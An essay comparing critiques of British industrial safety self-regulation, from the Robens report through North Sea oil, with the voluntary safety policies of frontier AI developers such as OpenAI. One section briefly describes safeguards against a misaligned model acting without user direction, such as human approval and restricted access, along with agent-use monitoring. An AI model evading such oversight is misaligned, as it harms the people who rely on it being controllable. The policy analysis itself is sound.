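# Profit and safety in frontier AI companies, compared with critiques of British industrial self-regulation

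## Self-regulation in British safety law and in frontier AI

Under self-regulation, those who create a risk also set, apply or check the rules that limit it, whether or not a legal duty backs those rules. British workplace safety law has relied on a form of self-regulation since 1974. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have relied on another form since 2023, when the first of them published safety policies. In these documents, a developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards those capabilities require.

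In both British industry and frontier AI, the firm that has to take a precaution also bears the resulting expense or delay. Critics of the British system, citing factories and North Sea oil, argued that this arrangement fails when production and safety conflict. Whether their argument applies to AI depends first on what each system requires firms to do, and those requirements differ more than the shared term "self-regulation" suggests.

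### The old factory law and the Robens committee

Parliament made British safety law piecemeal over more than a century, often in response to a disaster or to the problems of a single trade. In *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, the historian Christopher Sirrs counts five Acts for particular industries and almost five hundred detailed regulations by the 1960s. About 8 million workers, including school and hospital staff, still had no statutory protection. They made up nearly a third of the working population. Reported factory accidents rose to 268,648 in 1964, the highest figure since the Second World War, although inspectors attributed part of the rise to better reporting.

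In May 1970 the Labour employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee of inquiry under Lord Robens, a former trade union official and Labour MP who chaired the National Coal Board, which ran the nationalised coal industry. The choice was contentious because the tribunal that investigated the 1966 Aberfan disaster had been highly critical of Robens and the Board. A colliery spoil heap had collapsed onto the Welsh village, killing 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren. The committee published the Robens report in July 1972.

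*Why Robens?* (2022), by the former factory inspector David Ashton, sets out the Robens committee's argument paragraph by paragraph. The committee complained of "too much law of the wrong type". Most of the rules dealt with physical things such as machine guards, ventilation and lighting, and few with training or management. They were also slow to change. Recent factory regulations had taken five years on average from first draft to promulgation, and one had taken fifteen. Meanwhile, chemical plants were storing dangerous substances in ever larger quantities. In England, five government departments, seven inspectorates and the local authorities shared the work.

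The committee also noted that nobody had broken a specific regulation in five out of six reported factory accidents, and took this as a sign that detailed rules missed the real causes. The figure is weaker evidence than the committee assumed, because it could suggest a need for better rules as easily as for fewer, and because the accident reports behind it were poor. Sirrs mentions a 1964 survey which found that industry was reporting two in five notifiable accidents incorrectly.

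The committee thought apathy mattered more than any of this, calling it "the most important single reason for accidents at work". It believed that people who live under a mass of detailed rules, enforced by outsiders, come to think of safety as the outsiders' business and do only what the rules specify, so adding rules and inspectors makes the apathy worse. It placed the primary responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them". Some readers have taken this emphasis on apathy as blaming the injured. Ashton answers that the committee told employers to look to their own attitudes first, beginning in the boardroom.

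Sirrs is more sceptical about how the committee reached this view. The factory inspectors had long believed that rigid enforcement would do harm, because firms would stop asking them for advice. He argues that the committee adopted this belief early, without much question, and set aside the trade unions' case for more inspectors and more detailed regulation. Ashton acknowledges this influence but points to the breadth of the inquiry, which received over 200 submissions from 183 organisations and individuals. Both can be right, since the committee consulted widely but its central premise was one its sponsoring department already held.

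The report's best-known conclusion, in paragraph 41, is that "we need a more effectively self-regulating system." Firms would write a safety policy, define responsibilities from the board down to the shop floor, check safety systematically, and consult workers, who the committee believed shared a "natural identity of interest" with employers on safety. The state would replace many Acts with one, set up a single national authority, and merge the inspectorates into one whose basic function would be to give advice. Voluntary codes would replace statutory regulations wherever possible. The committee denied that it was "advocating a slacker approach". It wanted inspectors, freed from routine visits, to concentrate on serious problems, and it wanted stronger legal requirements for major hazards. Sirrs finds "self-regulation" a problematic name for the scheme because Robens never proposed to abandon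 regulation.

The committee's own material gives mixed evidence on how far firms will act unprompted. The committee was encouraged by the spread of joint safety committees, in which managers and workers discuss hazards. By 1969 these covered nearly 70% of the workforce in factories with more than 50 employees. But Sirrs found that their number in the largest workplaces had fallen between 1956 and 1964, and that the later growth came after a minister threatened in 1966 to make them compulsory. The effort the committee counted as voluntary was therefore at least partly a response to the prospect of law.

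### General duties with an inspectorate behind them

Two years after the report, Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which is built around a short set of general duties. Under section 2, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all employees, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 creates a similar duty towards people outside the firm whom its work may endanger. Under section 6, anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work must carry out the necessary testing and do research to discover and reduce the risks it may pose. These sections let the employer choose the means and do not specify particular measures, such as a guard or a ventilation rate.

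The statement required by section 2(3) is the closest British counterpart to an AI safety policy. Employers must write down their general policy on health and safety and their arrangements for carrying it out, revise the statement as often as appropriate, and bring it to the notice of all employees. But an employer who writes a good statement and runs a dangerous plant still breaches the general duty, because that duty concerns the plant itself.

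Enforcement fell mainly to a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set up in 1975 (Ashton, Eves and colleagues, *Reflections on Robens*). Section 18 of the 1974 Act requires HSE to make adequate arrangements for enforcement, except where another authority, such as a local council, has that task. Under section 21, an inspector who believes that a firm is breaking the law can serve an improvement notice, which gives reasons and sets a deadline for putting the matter right. A prohibition notice stops an activity until the firm has remedied specified faults. In *Types of notice*, HSE tells inspectors not to defer the stop where only immediate action will control a risk of serious injury.

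The Act also shifts the burden of proof. Under section 40, an employer accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 an MP asked the government to put that burden on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered, as part of their statutory duty, what means were practicable (Hansard, 18 February 1975).

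### What "reasonably practicable" requires

The Act does not define "reasonably practicable", its most important phrase. The usual definition comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A section of underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, Mr Edwards. His widow sued, and the Board answered that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The advice charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains that the case fell under the Coal Mines Act 1911, which made the owner liable for an insecure roof unless he could prove that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

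The court held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and escapes the duty only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* concludes that this differs from an ordinary balancing of costs and benefits. The law can require a precaution even if it costs more than the harm it prevents is worth.

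HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a worked example, using money values from 2003, in which an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The probability of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the expected number of explosions is 25 × 0.00001 = 0.00025. HSE values a prevented death at £1,336,800, so the deaths contribute 20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00025 = £6,684. The injuries, at lower values, bring the total benefit of removing the risk to £9,283.

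An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to £9,283. Under the British test, the company must pay for a safety measure unless its cost exceeds the benefit multiplied by a "disproportion factor". HSE thinks a factor above 10 unlikely, but for an accident of this kind the company would have to justify a smaller one, which puts the limit at around £93,000. A £50,000 safety valve could therefore well be compulsory, even at more than five times its expected benefit, but a £200,000 valve probably would not be.

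The test is imprecise in some respects. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE acknowledges that it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and that the courts have supplied no authoritative list of factors. The trade magazine SHP adds, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act. The treatment of lost output is clearer. A firm may count as a cost the business it loses by shutting down to install a safety measure. If it only postpones production, it may count little more than the interest and some extra operating costs. For example, oil that stays in the field while a crew works on the platform is not lost production.

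### What a frontier developer's safety policy contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical AI safety policy. Anthropic and Meta have published similar documents, and OpenAI acknowledges borrowing from both. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that might lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is an AI system's ability to speed up AI research.

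OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each of these, which are levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards are meant to apply. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The "Critical" threshold covers unprecedented dangers, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. Safeguards for a model at this threshold must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

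OpenAI runs automated tests, called evaluations, on every model the framework covers. It decides beforehand which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Slower studies may follow, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold rests on "holistic judgment" rather than on the scores alone.

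If a model crosses a threshold, the staff write a report that gives a safeguard for each route to severe harm and evidence that the safeguard works. Safeguards against malicious users include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting who has access. Safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might cause harm without a user directing it to, include requiring human approval of its actions and limiting the systems it can reach.

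Everyone who makes these decisions works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The company's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and may do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework follow the same process. OpenAI brings in outside testers when suitable testing is available and the company judges that a deployment warrants it.

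AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the 2025 text clearer than its predecessor, but objected that it barely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so it "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, though "reasonably practicable" is not very precise either. A developer also could not easily copy the chemical plant's calculation, because there is no accident record from which to estimate how often a model will help someone make a pathogen. The two phrases differ in who settles a doubtful case. An employer may have to persuade an inspector and then a court, and bears the burden of proof, whereas OpenAI has to persuade its chief executive and, if the board chooses to get involved, the board.

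OpenAI applied this procedure in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened its security controls, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. These measures were a real burden, and the company accepted them within a day of reaching its conclusion. But the pause was partial, while OpenAI's policy refers to halting development until a Critical standard exists. OpenAI itself had to decide whether "cannot rule out" amounted to crossing the threshold and whether the new controls amounted to such a standard.

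### Three arrangements under one name

People use "self-regulation" for at least three things, and the argument about profit and safety has a different force against each.

One form of self-regulation is the voluntary promise. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework, published that December, "a living document". No safety statute obliged the company to write it, keep to it or leave it unchanged. Such a promise can still bind a developer loosely, through reputation and through employees who take it seriously, but no inspector enforces it.

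Another form of self-regulation is a rule that the firm writes itself but is legally obliged to publish or follow. The firm still chooses most of the content, but it commits an offence or a breach if it has no rule or, in some schemes, if it ignores the rule. The written statement under section 2(3) of the 1974 Act is an example, as is part of the AI policies since new laws in California and the European Union took effect. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with those laws. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements and so remain voluntary promises.

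Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act create another form of self-regulation, in which the law requires safety so far as is reasonably practicable, and the employer decides how to achieve it and answers for the result. HSE accepts that an employer who has gone beyond accepted good practice may later relax its measures to that level. The employer must still meet a legal minimum set by someone else, whereas a developer that relaxed a purely voluntary policy was left with whatever it chose to write next.

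The British critics attacked a regime with considerably more law behind it than the first AI policies had. The employers they wrote about owed a general duty to workers and the public, faced inspectors who could stop the work, and carried the burden of proof in court. If production pressure could weaken that regime, it should more easily weaken a promise with none of these legal supports, other things being equal. The difference may be smaller in practice, however, because a power to stop work restrains a firm only as far as inspectors are prepared to use it. The Robens committee wanted inspectors to advise first, and it wrote that rigorous enforcement through the extensive use of legal sanctions ran counter to its general philosophy.

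## Whether profit and safety conflict: the critics of the Robens report

The Robens committee's case for self-regulation rested on the claim that employers and workers both want fewer accidents, so the state can leave most decisions to them and largely confine itself to advice. But if employers can profit from risks that fall on workers, self-regulation leaves decisions about safety to people who gain from taking those risks.

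The claim appears in paragraph 66 of the Robens report, which *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018) reproduces at length. The committee saw "a greater natural identity of interest" between the two sides of industry over safety than over most other matters. That comparison leaves room for some conflict, but the committee also said there was no legitimate scope for "bargaining" over safety, only for discussion, joint inspection and working out solutions together. A trade union that accepts this can no longer treat safety as something it has to win from an employer, like a pay rise.

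Neither unions nor employers rejected this way of thinking outright. In February 1972 their main bodies, the Trades Union Congress and the Confederation of British Industry, issued a joint statement that called a written company safety policy the "essential foundation-stone" of any effective safety organisation. The socialist journal International Socialism attacked the unions for signing it, objecting in particular to the idea that employees should improve safety in the company's interests as well as their own. It traced this "particularly dangerous form of rot" to the Robens report.

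More detailed criticism came in 1973. The lawyer A. D. Woolf published an article entitled "Robens Report: The Wrong Approach?", and two Bristol sociologists, Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong, published a pamphlet called *Safety or Profit*. Criminologists later took up the same theme. In outline, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Precautions cost a firm money or time.
2. Firms judge their managers mainly on output.
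3. Workers, not the firm, bear most of the harm from an accident.
4. A firm left to itself will therefore take fewer precautions than it should.

### What an accident costs the firm

The dispute was over whether safer firms recover what they spend on precautions. Nobody denied that precautions cost money, an assumption built into the legal test of what is "reasonably practicable".

The Robens committee thought that profit and safety would often coincide. An accident interrupts production, damages plant, takes up managers' time and raises insurance premiums. A trade federation for soap and candle makers estimated that an accident that kept someone off work cost between £50 and £350, and the training board for shipbuilding estimated that accidents cost its industry £9 million a year. The committee believed that few firms had calculated these costs, and that those that did would manage safety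 as carefully as production. This is the best argument that employers and workers share an interest in safety, because it does not depend on employers' goodwill.

But it covers only some precautions. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and has a probability *p* of preventing an accident. The accident would cost the firm *F*, and would cost everyone else, mainly the injured worker, *W*. The precaution pays for itself if *C* is less than *pF*. Counting everyone's losses, it is worth taking if *C* is less than *p*(*F* + *W*). Precautions that cost between these two amounts are worthwhile but unprofitable.

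In an invented example, a £30 machine guard has a one in five chance of preventing an accident that would cost the firm £100 and the worker £400. The firm's expected saving is £20, so it loses £10 by fitting the guard, although the expected saving to the firm and worker combined is £100. Both would benefit from an equally effective £15 guard, but only the worker gains from the £30 one. How far their interests coincide therefore depends on how much of an accident's cost the firm bears. The law would require the £30 guard, since its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk.

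The Robens report contains a good deal of evidence for its critics' view that profit and safety can conflict. Injured workers drew benefits from a state fund to which employers contributed at a flat rate per employee, so a careless firm paid no more than a careful one of the same size. Many people told the committee that liability insurance had a similar effect, because it spread the cost of claims across firms. The Exchequer paid for most of the medical care. When a worker died, the employer lost output only until someone else filled the job, but the national economy lost that worker's output permanently.

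The committee recognised the problem. It noted that William Beveridge, whose 1942 report shaped the post-war welfare state, had wanted dangerous industries to pay a special levy, but the government of the day had refused. It recommended a detailed study of contributions that would vary with a firm's claims record. In the terms used above, it wanted to raise *F*. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of its premise, because an employer whose interests already matched the workers' would not need the extra charge.

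Industrial disease widens the gap further, because the harm may appear decades after the exposure. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos dust, killed 112 people in 1968. In 1970 a court awarded very substantial damages to employees of a London asbestos firm, but the firm's premises had closed two years earlier, so the award came too late to influence how the firm ran the factory.

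### Pressure to keep production going

The committee also accepted much of what the critics said about managers. It warned that good intentions in the boardroom were useless if managers closer to the shop floor "remain preoccupied exclusively with production problems". It had the impression that clear responsibility for safety usually stopped somewhere in middle management. It wanted the firms in each industry to raise their standards together, so that "fear of unfair competitive advantage" would not hold them back. The committee thus implicitly conceded that a firm might lose by being safer than its rivals.

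Unlike its critics, the committee regarded all this as bad management, which it thought better organisation could put right. It had visited one firm that paid new recruits a bonus for passing a safety test, held monthly safety meetings in every department and carried out regular safety audits. That firm's accident rate was about a fifth of the average for its industry. A single firm picked out for its good record is weak evidence of what made it safe, but it does show that competition does not make high accident rates inevitable, since accident rates can differ this much even among firms in the same market.

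Nichols and Armstrong chose a firm in which apathy, the committee's main explanation for accidents, seemed an unlikely cause. Housden's (1974) review of their pamphlet, *Safety or Profit*, describes a large company with a "progressive" management, a well-developed safety organisation and workers who took safety seriously. The firm still had many accidents. Nichols and Armstrong examined five of them, relying largely on the workers' own accounts, and traced all five to constant pressure for production.

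In Nichols and Armstrong's account, the men were trying to keep a process running, or to restart it after something had gone wrong. They broke the company's safety rules because stopping the job to follow them would have reduced the output that foremen and managers wanted, not because they were indifferent to danger. They regularly took such short cuts to cope with that demand. Nichols and Armstrong therefore doubted that foremen could do what the committee hoped. Housden reports their view that only the workers could resist the pressure, and that foremen had deliberately distanced themselves from them.

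Five accidents at one company cannot show how many accidents in Britain had this cause. Housden, writing in a socialist journal and agreeing with the pamphlet's politics, calls the five typical but gives no figures. The cases are still stronger evidence than their number suggests, because the committee's remedy was awareness and organisation, and this firm apparently had both.

The pamphlet also casts doubt on how the committee read its own statistics. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months, during which 270 reportable accidents occurred, only 50 of them from clear breaches of regulations. The inspectors put most of the accidents down to working habits, untidy sites and human error, so they doubted that extra rules would have made a difference. But working habits have causes too. A worker may reach into a moving machine out of carelessness, or because the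 foreman complains whenever the machine stops, and a report that records only the immediate cause will look the same in both cases.

The critics oversimplify in one respect when they describe managers as wanting output and workers as wanting safety. Workers whose pay depends on what they produce also gain from a short cut, at least until it causes an accident. This weakens the claim that the two sides' interests always conflict, but it does little to support the committee's position, because both sides may prefer speed on an ordinary day while only the workers risk injury.

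### What the law added to the firm's incentives

The critics' conclusion is about a firm "left to itself", but the committee wanted a general law, notices that could stop dangerous work, and higher fines for the worst offenders. Pritchard's doctoral thesis, *Health and safety at work* (2004), cites the criticism that the committee claimed to balance state regulation against voluntary effort but heavily favoured voluntary effort. Whether that matters depends on how much pressure the law put on firms in practice.

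Before 1974 the threat of prosecution put very little financial pressure on firms to comply with safety law. Factory inspectors told the committee that they rarely visited a workplace without finding several breaches for which they could prosecute. In 1970 they made some 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences. The average fine was £40, so the fines came to less than 40 pence per visit. A firm that looked only at its accounts would have had no reason to spend anything on avoiding a conviction, apart from bad publicity in the local press, which inspectors thought firms feared.

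W. G. Carson, a criminologist who later studied safety in the North Sea oil industry, found the same pattern in the inspectors' files. His 1970 study covered 200 firms in south-east England in the first half of the 1960s. Inspectors recorded about 3,800 offences by these firms and prosecuted in only about 1.5% of cases. Carson saw these routine offences as white-collar crime that the authorities did not treat as crime.

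The committee knew how few prosecutions there were, but drew a different conclusion. It thought most breaches came from carelessness, oversight, ignorance, lack of means or inefficiency, and few from reckless indifference. Punishing the more common kinds in a criminal court was, in its words, "largely an irrelevancy". Preparing a case also took time that an inspector could have used to get the fault fixed. The committee therefore recommended prosecution only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury.

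This reasoning treats the causes of a breach as fixed. If firms learned from fines averaging £40 that carelessness carried little penalty, then weak enforcement caused some of the carelessness. The committee's own examples are mixed evidence. Inspectors visited the London asbestos firm many times between 1953 and 1968 and won a prosecution in 1964, but they apparently never asked a court to order improvements, even though they knew that conditions were bad. Neither advice nor an ordinary prosecution had worked there. The committee blamed the weakness of the inspectors' legal powers and the inspectors' unfamiliarity with them, and the notices it proposed were a sensible response.

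In another case, an inspector told a laundry owner that a spin-dryer was defective. The owner moved it to a self-service launderette he also owned, where no safety Act applied because the premises had no staff. The machine later very seriously injured two children. The owner knew about the fault and kept the machine in use where the inspector had no authority, so apathy is a poor description of his conduct.

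Sandra Dawson and colleagues examined how the new system worked in their 1988 book *Safety at Work: The Limits of Self-Regulation*. They studied firms in chemicals, construction and retailing, and concluded that self-regulation depends on a firm being both willing and able to control its hazards. Firms varied considerably in both respects, and outside pressure did much to keep them willing. Their view is more moderate than Nichols and Armstrong's, since it leaves room for self-regulation to work in a large chemical company with specialist staff, while giving reasons to expect less of it on a building site where small subcontractors come and go.

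### Should inspectors persuade or police?

In 1990 and 1991 the *British Journal of Criminology* published a debate about what inspectors should do when they find a breach. Frank Pearce and Steve Tombs argued that a company exists to make profits and will break safety law when doing so is profitable, so inspectors should police firms as potential offenders rather than presume good faith. They also accused the academics who studied inspectors of moving from describing inspectors' preference for persuasion to defending it.

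The academic Keith Hawkins defended persuasion. He called his first reply "Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy and Aunt Sally", after the fairground figure that people throw things at, because he thought his opponents had set up a caricature. An inspector who tries persuasion first can still prosecute. Hawkins later made an inside study of HSE's decisions to prosecute. Tombs and Whyte (2010), in *A deadly consensus*, quote his description of inspectors preoccupied with practical solutions to immediate problems. Inspectors deal face to face with the people they regulate, who usually have to spend time and money to put a fault right, so compliance takes on "a negotiated character".

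The two sides differed partly over the facts and partly over how to act on them. Hawkins was probably right about how inspectors see their work, and an inspector who depends on a firm's staff for information has good reason to stay on good terms with them. But this does not show that negotiation produces enough safety. If remedies are negotiable because they cost money, then profit and safety still conflict, and how the manager and the inspector resolve that conflict depends on what the inspector can threaten.

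The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine the two approaches. Under his scheme, regulators begin with persuasion, turn to deterrence if that fails, and finally put the offender out of action. Most firms never face the heavier penalties but know they exist. Tombs and Whyte object that governments like the persuasion, which is cheap and popular with business, and let the rest of the scheme decline. They call the result "regulatory degradation". Robens's system relied on firms, unions and inspectors, and if the unions and inspectors weaken, only the firm's own judgement remains. According to the University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50*, union membership peaked in 1979 and later declined.

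For the inspectors, Tombs and Whyte present figures from HSE and from campaigners' research, mostly for the years after 2000:

| Activity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line inspectors | April 2003 to April 2008 | down 12% |
| Inspections by HSE's largest division | 2002/03 to 2004/05 | down 26% |
| Investigations of major injuries | 2001/02 to 2006/07 | down 43% |
| Improvement and prohibition notices | 2002/03 to 2007/08 | down 42% |
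| Prosecutions | 1999/2000 to 2007/08 | down by half |

Tombs and Whyte link these falls to the Labour government's campaign to reduce "burdens on business". The Hampton review, which the Treasury set up in 2004, called for cutting inspections by up to a third across all regulators. A 2007 code told regulators to encourage economic progress and to intervene only where there was a clear case for protection. One inspector told Tombs and Whyte that "being a good thief taker counts for nothing" in this climate.

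Some of the falls look so steep because the comparison begins in a peak year. Measured from 1997/98 instead, prosecutions fell by 37% and prohibition notices by 29%, while improvement notices rose by 2%. Fewer notices could also mean that inspectors were finding fewer faults, but that is less likely given that they were carrying out far fewer inspections.

The fall in notices matters most for the argument with Hawkins. If HSE had only been replacing punishment with persuasion, improvement notices, the milder measure, should have stayed roughly level while prosecutions fell. But they fell by 44% in the five years after 2002/03, slightly more than prosecutions did. This suggests that a government can easily weaken a system built on persuasion, because outsiders cannot readily tell whether inspectors are being patient with companies or not visiting them. It does not prove that persuasion fails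 when a regulator has enough staff and political support.

### The injury record since 1974

Work in Great Britain has become much safer since 1974, but former officials and critics disagree about why. Ashton and colleagues acknowledge that some people credit the Robens report with transforming safety at work, while others dismiss its philosophy as "naïve and misconceived". Alan Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, gives the most careful defence of the report in *What difference did Robens make* (2022). He calculates that the rate of fatal injuries at work in Great Britain fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8% a year on average. The rate of non-fatal injuries fell by 72% between 1986/87 and 2019/20.

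Some of the 88% fall would have happened anyway. Deaths at work were already falling by about 3.5% a year in the 1960s, when the number of employees hardly changed. If the fatal injury rate had kept falling at that pace, it would have dropped by nearly 80% by 2019/20 without any new law. The actual rate that year was a little over half what the old trend would have produced. The difference is substantial but much smaller than the 88% suggests, and the comparison assumes that the old trend could have continued for four more decades.

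Britain's economy also changed. Mines and quarries alone accounted for a third of the fall in deaths between 1961 and 1970, and mining and manufacturing kept shrinking after 1974 as people moved into safer service jobs. A study for HSE by the Warwick Institute for Employment Research estimated the effect of such shifts on reported rates of major injuries and of injuries causing more than three days' absence, which fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. The changing mix of occupations would by itself have produced a fall of about 20%, which is some 60% of the total. Safer working practices and all other factors account for the remaining 40%, and the law can explain only part of that.

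Spence tries to avoid this problem by comparing Britain with other countries whose economies were changing in similar ways. For fatal injuries, the comparison does not favour the Robens system. Britain's fatal injury rate fell by 4.8% a year, compared with 4.7% in Poland, 4.6% in Canada, 4.5% in Spain, 4.4% in France and 4.2% in Japan over broadly similar periods. Over shorter periods, the rate fell by 7.2% a year in Germany and 1.1% in the United States. Britain's non-fatal injury rate fell by 4.0% a year, faster than in the United States, France and Spain but slightly slower than in Germany.

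The comparison assumes that none of these countries had the same system as Britain. But Tombs and Whyte mention that Robens's proposals became a model for safety legislation in Canada, so Canada may not be a fair test of what happens without them.

Britain does better on the level of risk. In 2018 its rate of fatal injury, adjusted for differences in industry, was 0.61 per 100,000 employees, about half the European Union average of 1.17. But the Robens committee had already observed in 1972 that Britain compared well with most other industrial countries, so its good position in 2018 may owe something to the older factory laws that the committee wanted to replace. Spence concludes that the post-1974 system deserves part of the credit for the fall in injuries, especially non-fatal ones, and reaches no verdict on ill health, which seems about as much as the figures support.

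The critics' own use of injury figures is less convincing. Tombs and Whyte claim that the continuing toll of death and injury shows the "consistent failure" of self-regulation, but it would show that only if some other system did better. Later in the same article, they describe injury data as too flawed to show whether the decline in enforcement has done harm. The timing also gives their argument little support, since inspections and prosecutions dropped after 2002 but fatal injury rates kept falling until around 2009/10, when they levelled off. The levelling off could be a delayed effect of reduced enforcement, but it could also reflect an end to the easy gains from closing mines and factories.

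Tombs and Whyte also argue that recessions make work more dangerous, because employers cut back on maintenance and training. They cite increases in the rate of fatal and major injuries between 1981 and 1985 of 31% in manufacturing and 45% in construction. The Warwick researchers found instead that major injuries rose in periods of growth, as firms took on new and inexperienced staff. The British economy was recovering for most of the years from 1981 to 1985, so Tombs and Whyte's figures may fit the Warwick explanation better. Both explanations involve commercial pressure on safety, but injury rates seem to be more clearly linked to high demand than to cost-cutting.

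The 1974 system combined self-regulation with general duties, inspectors and the power to stop work, so even strong evidence that it saved lives would not settle the argument about motives. Robens was right about firms' interests if they improved because they came to see accidents as a waste of money, but the critics were right if firms improved because an inspector might close the plant. Spence's figures cannot separate these two effects, so they do not directly support a safety policy that a company adopts without such a law, as frontier developers did in 2023.

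The injury record also leaves out the hazards that most resemble the ones in AI safety policies. Spence excludes diseases that take decades to develop, such as the asbestos-related cancer mesothelioma, which was killing around 2,500 people a year. He also excludes major hazards, which are rare accidents that can kill many people at once, and suggests that studies of these should count warning signs such as offshore oil and gas leaks. If a platform's managers put off maintenance to keep the oil flowing, its injury rate can stay low for years while the risk of an explosion rises.

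## Production pressure in North Sea oil

Factory inspectors had no stake in the output that owners wanted, but the British government wanted North Sea oil as urgently as the companies did. Until after 1988, the department responsible for extracting the oil also enforced safety on the platforms. W. G. Carson, who had earlier studied the factory inspectors, examined the consequences in *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (1982). In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 men.

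Critics of the industry took the disaster as confirmation of Carson's argument, and it does support much of what he wrote about the regulator. The evidence that a wish to keep producing caused the deaths is less consistent, and some of it supports more mundane explanations.

### Why speed came first

*Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (Whyte, 1999) explains that Carson's argument starts from the public finances. In the early 1970s Britain was heading into a balance-of-payments crisis, and in 1973 the price of benchmark Arabian crude rose from $1.80 a barrel to $11.65. Oil from British waters would cut the import bill and bring in tax. But the government relied on multinational companies to pay for the drilling, so it offered terms that encouraged them to drill fast. Carson called this the "political economy of speed". Dick Mabon, an energy minister from 1976 to 1979, later said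 that producing 2 million barrels a day by 1980 had been "like a wartime objective".

The government gave up revenue and seabed to save time. In the 1971–72 licensing round it allocated 267 blocks of seabed for £2.7 million, or about £10,000 each. An experimental auction of 15 blocks had raised £37 million, or nearly £2.5 million each. Companies may have bid high for unusually promising blocks, but that can hardly explain a price more than 200 times higher. The government also gave up its claim to an area disputed with Norway, where large amounts of oil were later found, because a court case would have delayed drilling.

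Safety law developed under the same pressure. Parliament passed a separate Act for offshore installations in 1971. The government extended the Health and Safety at Work Act to the North Sea only in 1977, and left out the regulations that allowed trade unions to appoint safety representatives. Officials negotiated the rules with the UK Offshore Operators Association, which represented the oil companies collectively. The workers had no equivalent body, because the unions had largely failed to organise the platforms. Inspection stayed with the Department of Energy's petroleum engineering division, which also advised ministers on developing oilfields.

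On this account, lives could be put at risk without anyone deciding to sacrifice them, because ministers, officials and companies all wanted to save time, and nobody with similar influence wanted to slow down for the sake of safety.

Whyte adds that, although the pressure for speed was real, the government may have yielded to it more than it needed to. The companies often warned that new taxes or controls would drive investment away, and ministers tended to believe them. But in 1974 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, quoted a BP director who said of Labour's plans for the industry, "It would be too late to stop even if we wanted to." If the companies had invested so much in the North Sea that they would accept higher taxes, they would probably have accepted stricter safety rules too.

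### Deaths offshore and their causes

Carson compared the risk of being killed at work offshore with the risk in the most dangerous industries on land:

| Compared with | Workers on British installations | Divers |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | about 11 times | 50 times |
| Mining | nearly 9 times | 38 times |
| Quarrying | nearly 6 times | 26 times |

Other figures from the period are similar. The University of Glasgow's *Working offshore* cites a British Medical Association report covering January to September 1975, which put oil workers' risk of death at ten times that of coal miners and more than twice that of fishermen. The death rate among divers was 1%.

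These ratios rest on small numbers. Just over 100 people had died in the British offshore industry by the time Carson published, so a few accidents could shift a year's rate considerably. Carson was also cautious about the official statistics. Even so, chance is unlikely to produce a death rate nine or ten times that of mining.

Carson examined the reports of fatal accident inquiries and found that most of the deaths in North Sea oil had causes familiar from work on land. Supervision and communication were poor, crews took short cuts under pressure, and firms neglected maintenance or elementary precautions. The usual explanation for the deaths had been that the men worked at the frontier of technology in terrible seas.

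Jake Molloy, who later led an offshore union, described a case of this kind to the University of Glasgow. On the Ninian Central platform in the 1980s, a man received a permit to remove a valve from a well and was told the well was isolated, but nobody had isolated it. When he tapped the valve, it shot off and just missed his head, and the oil and gas partly blinded him.

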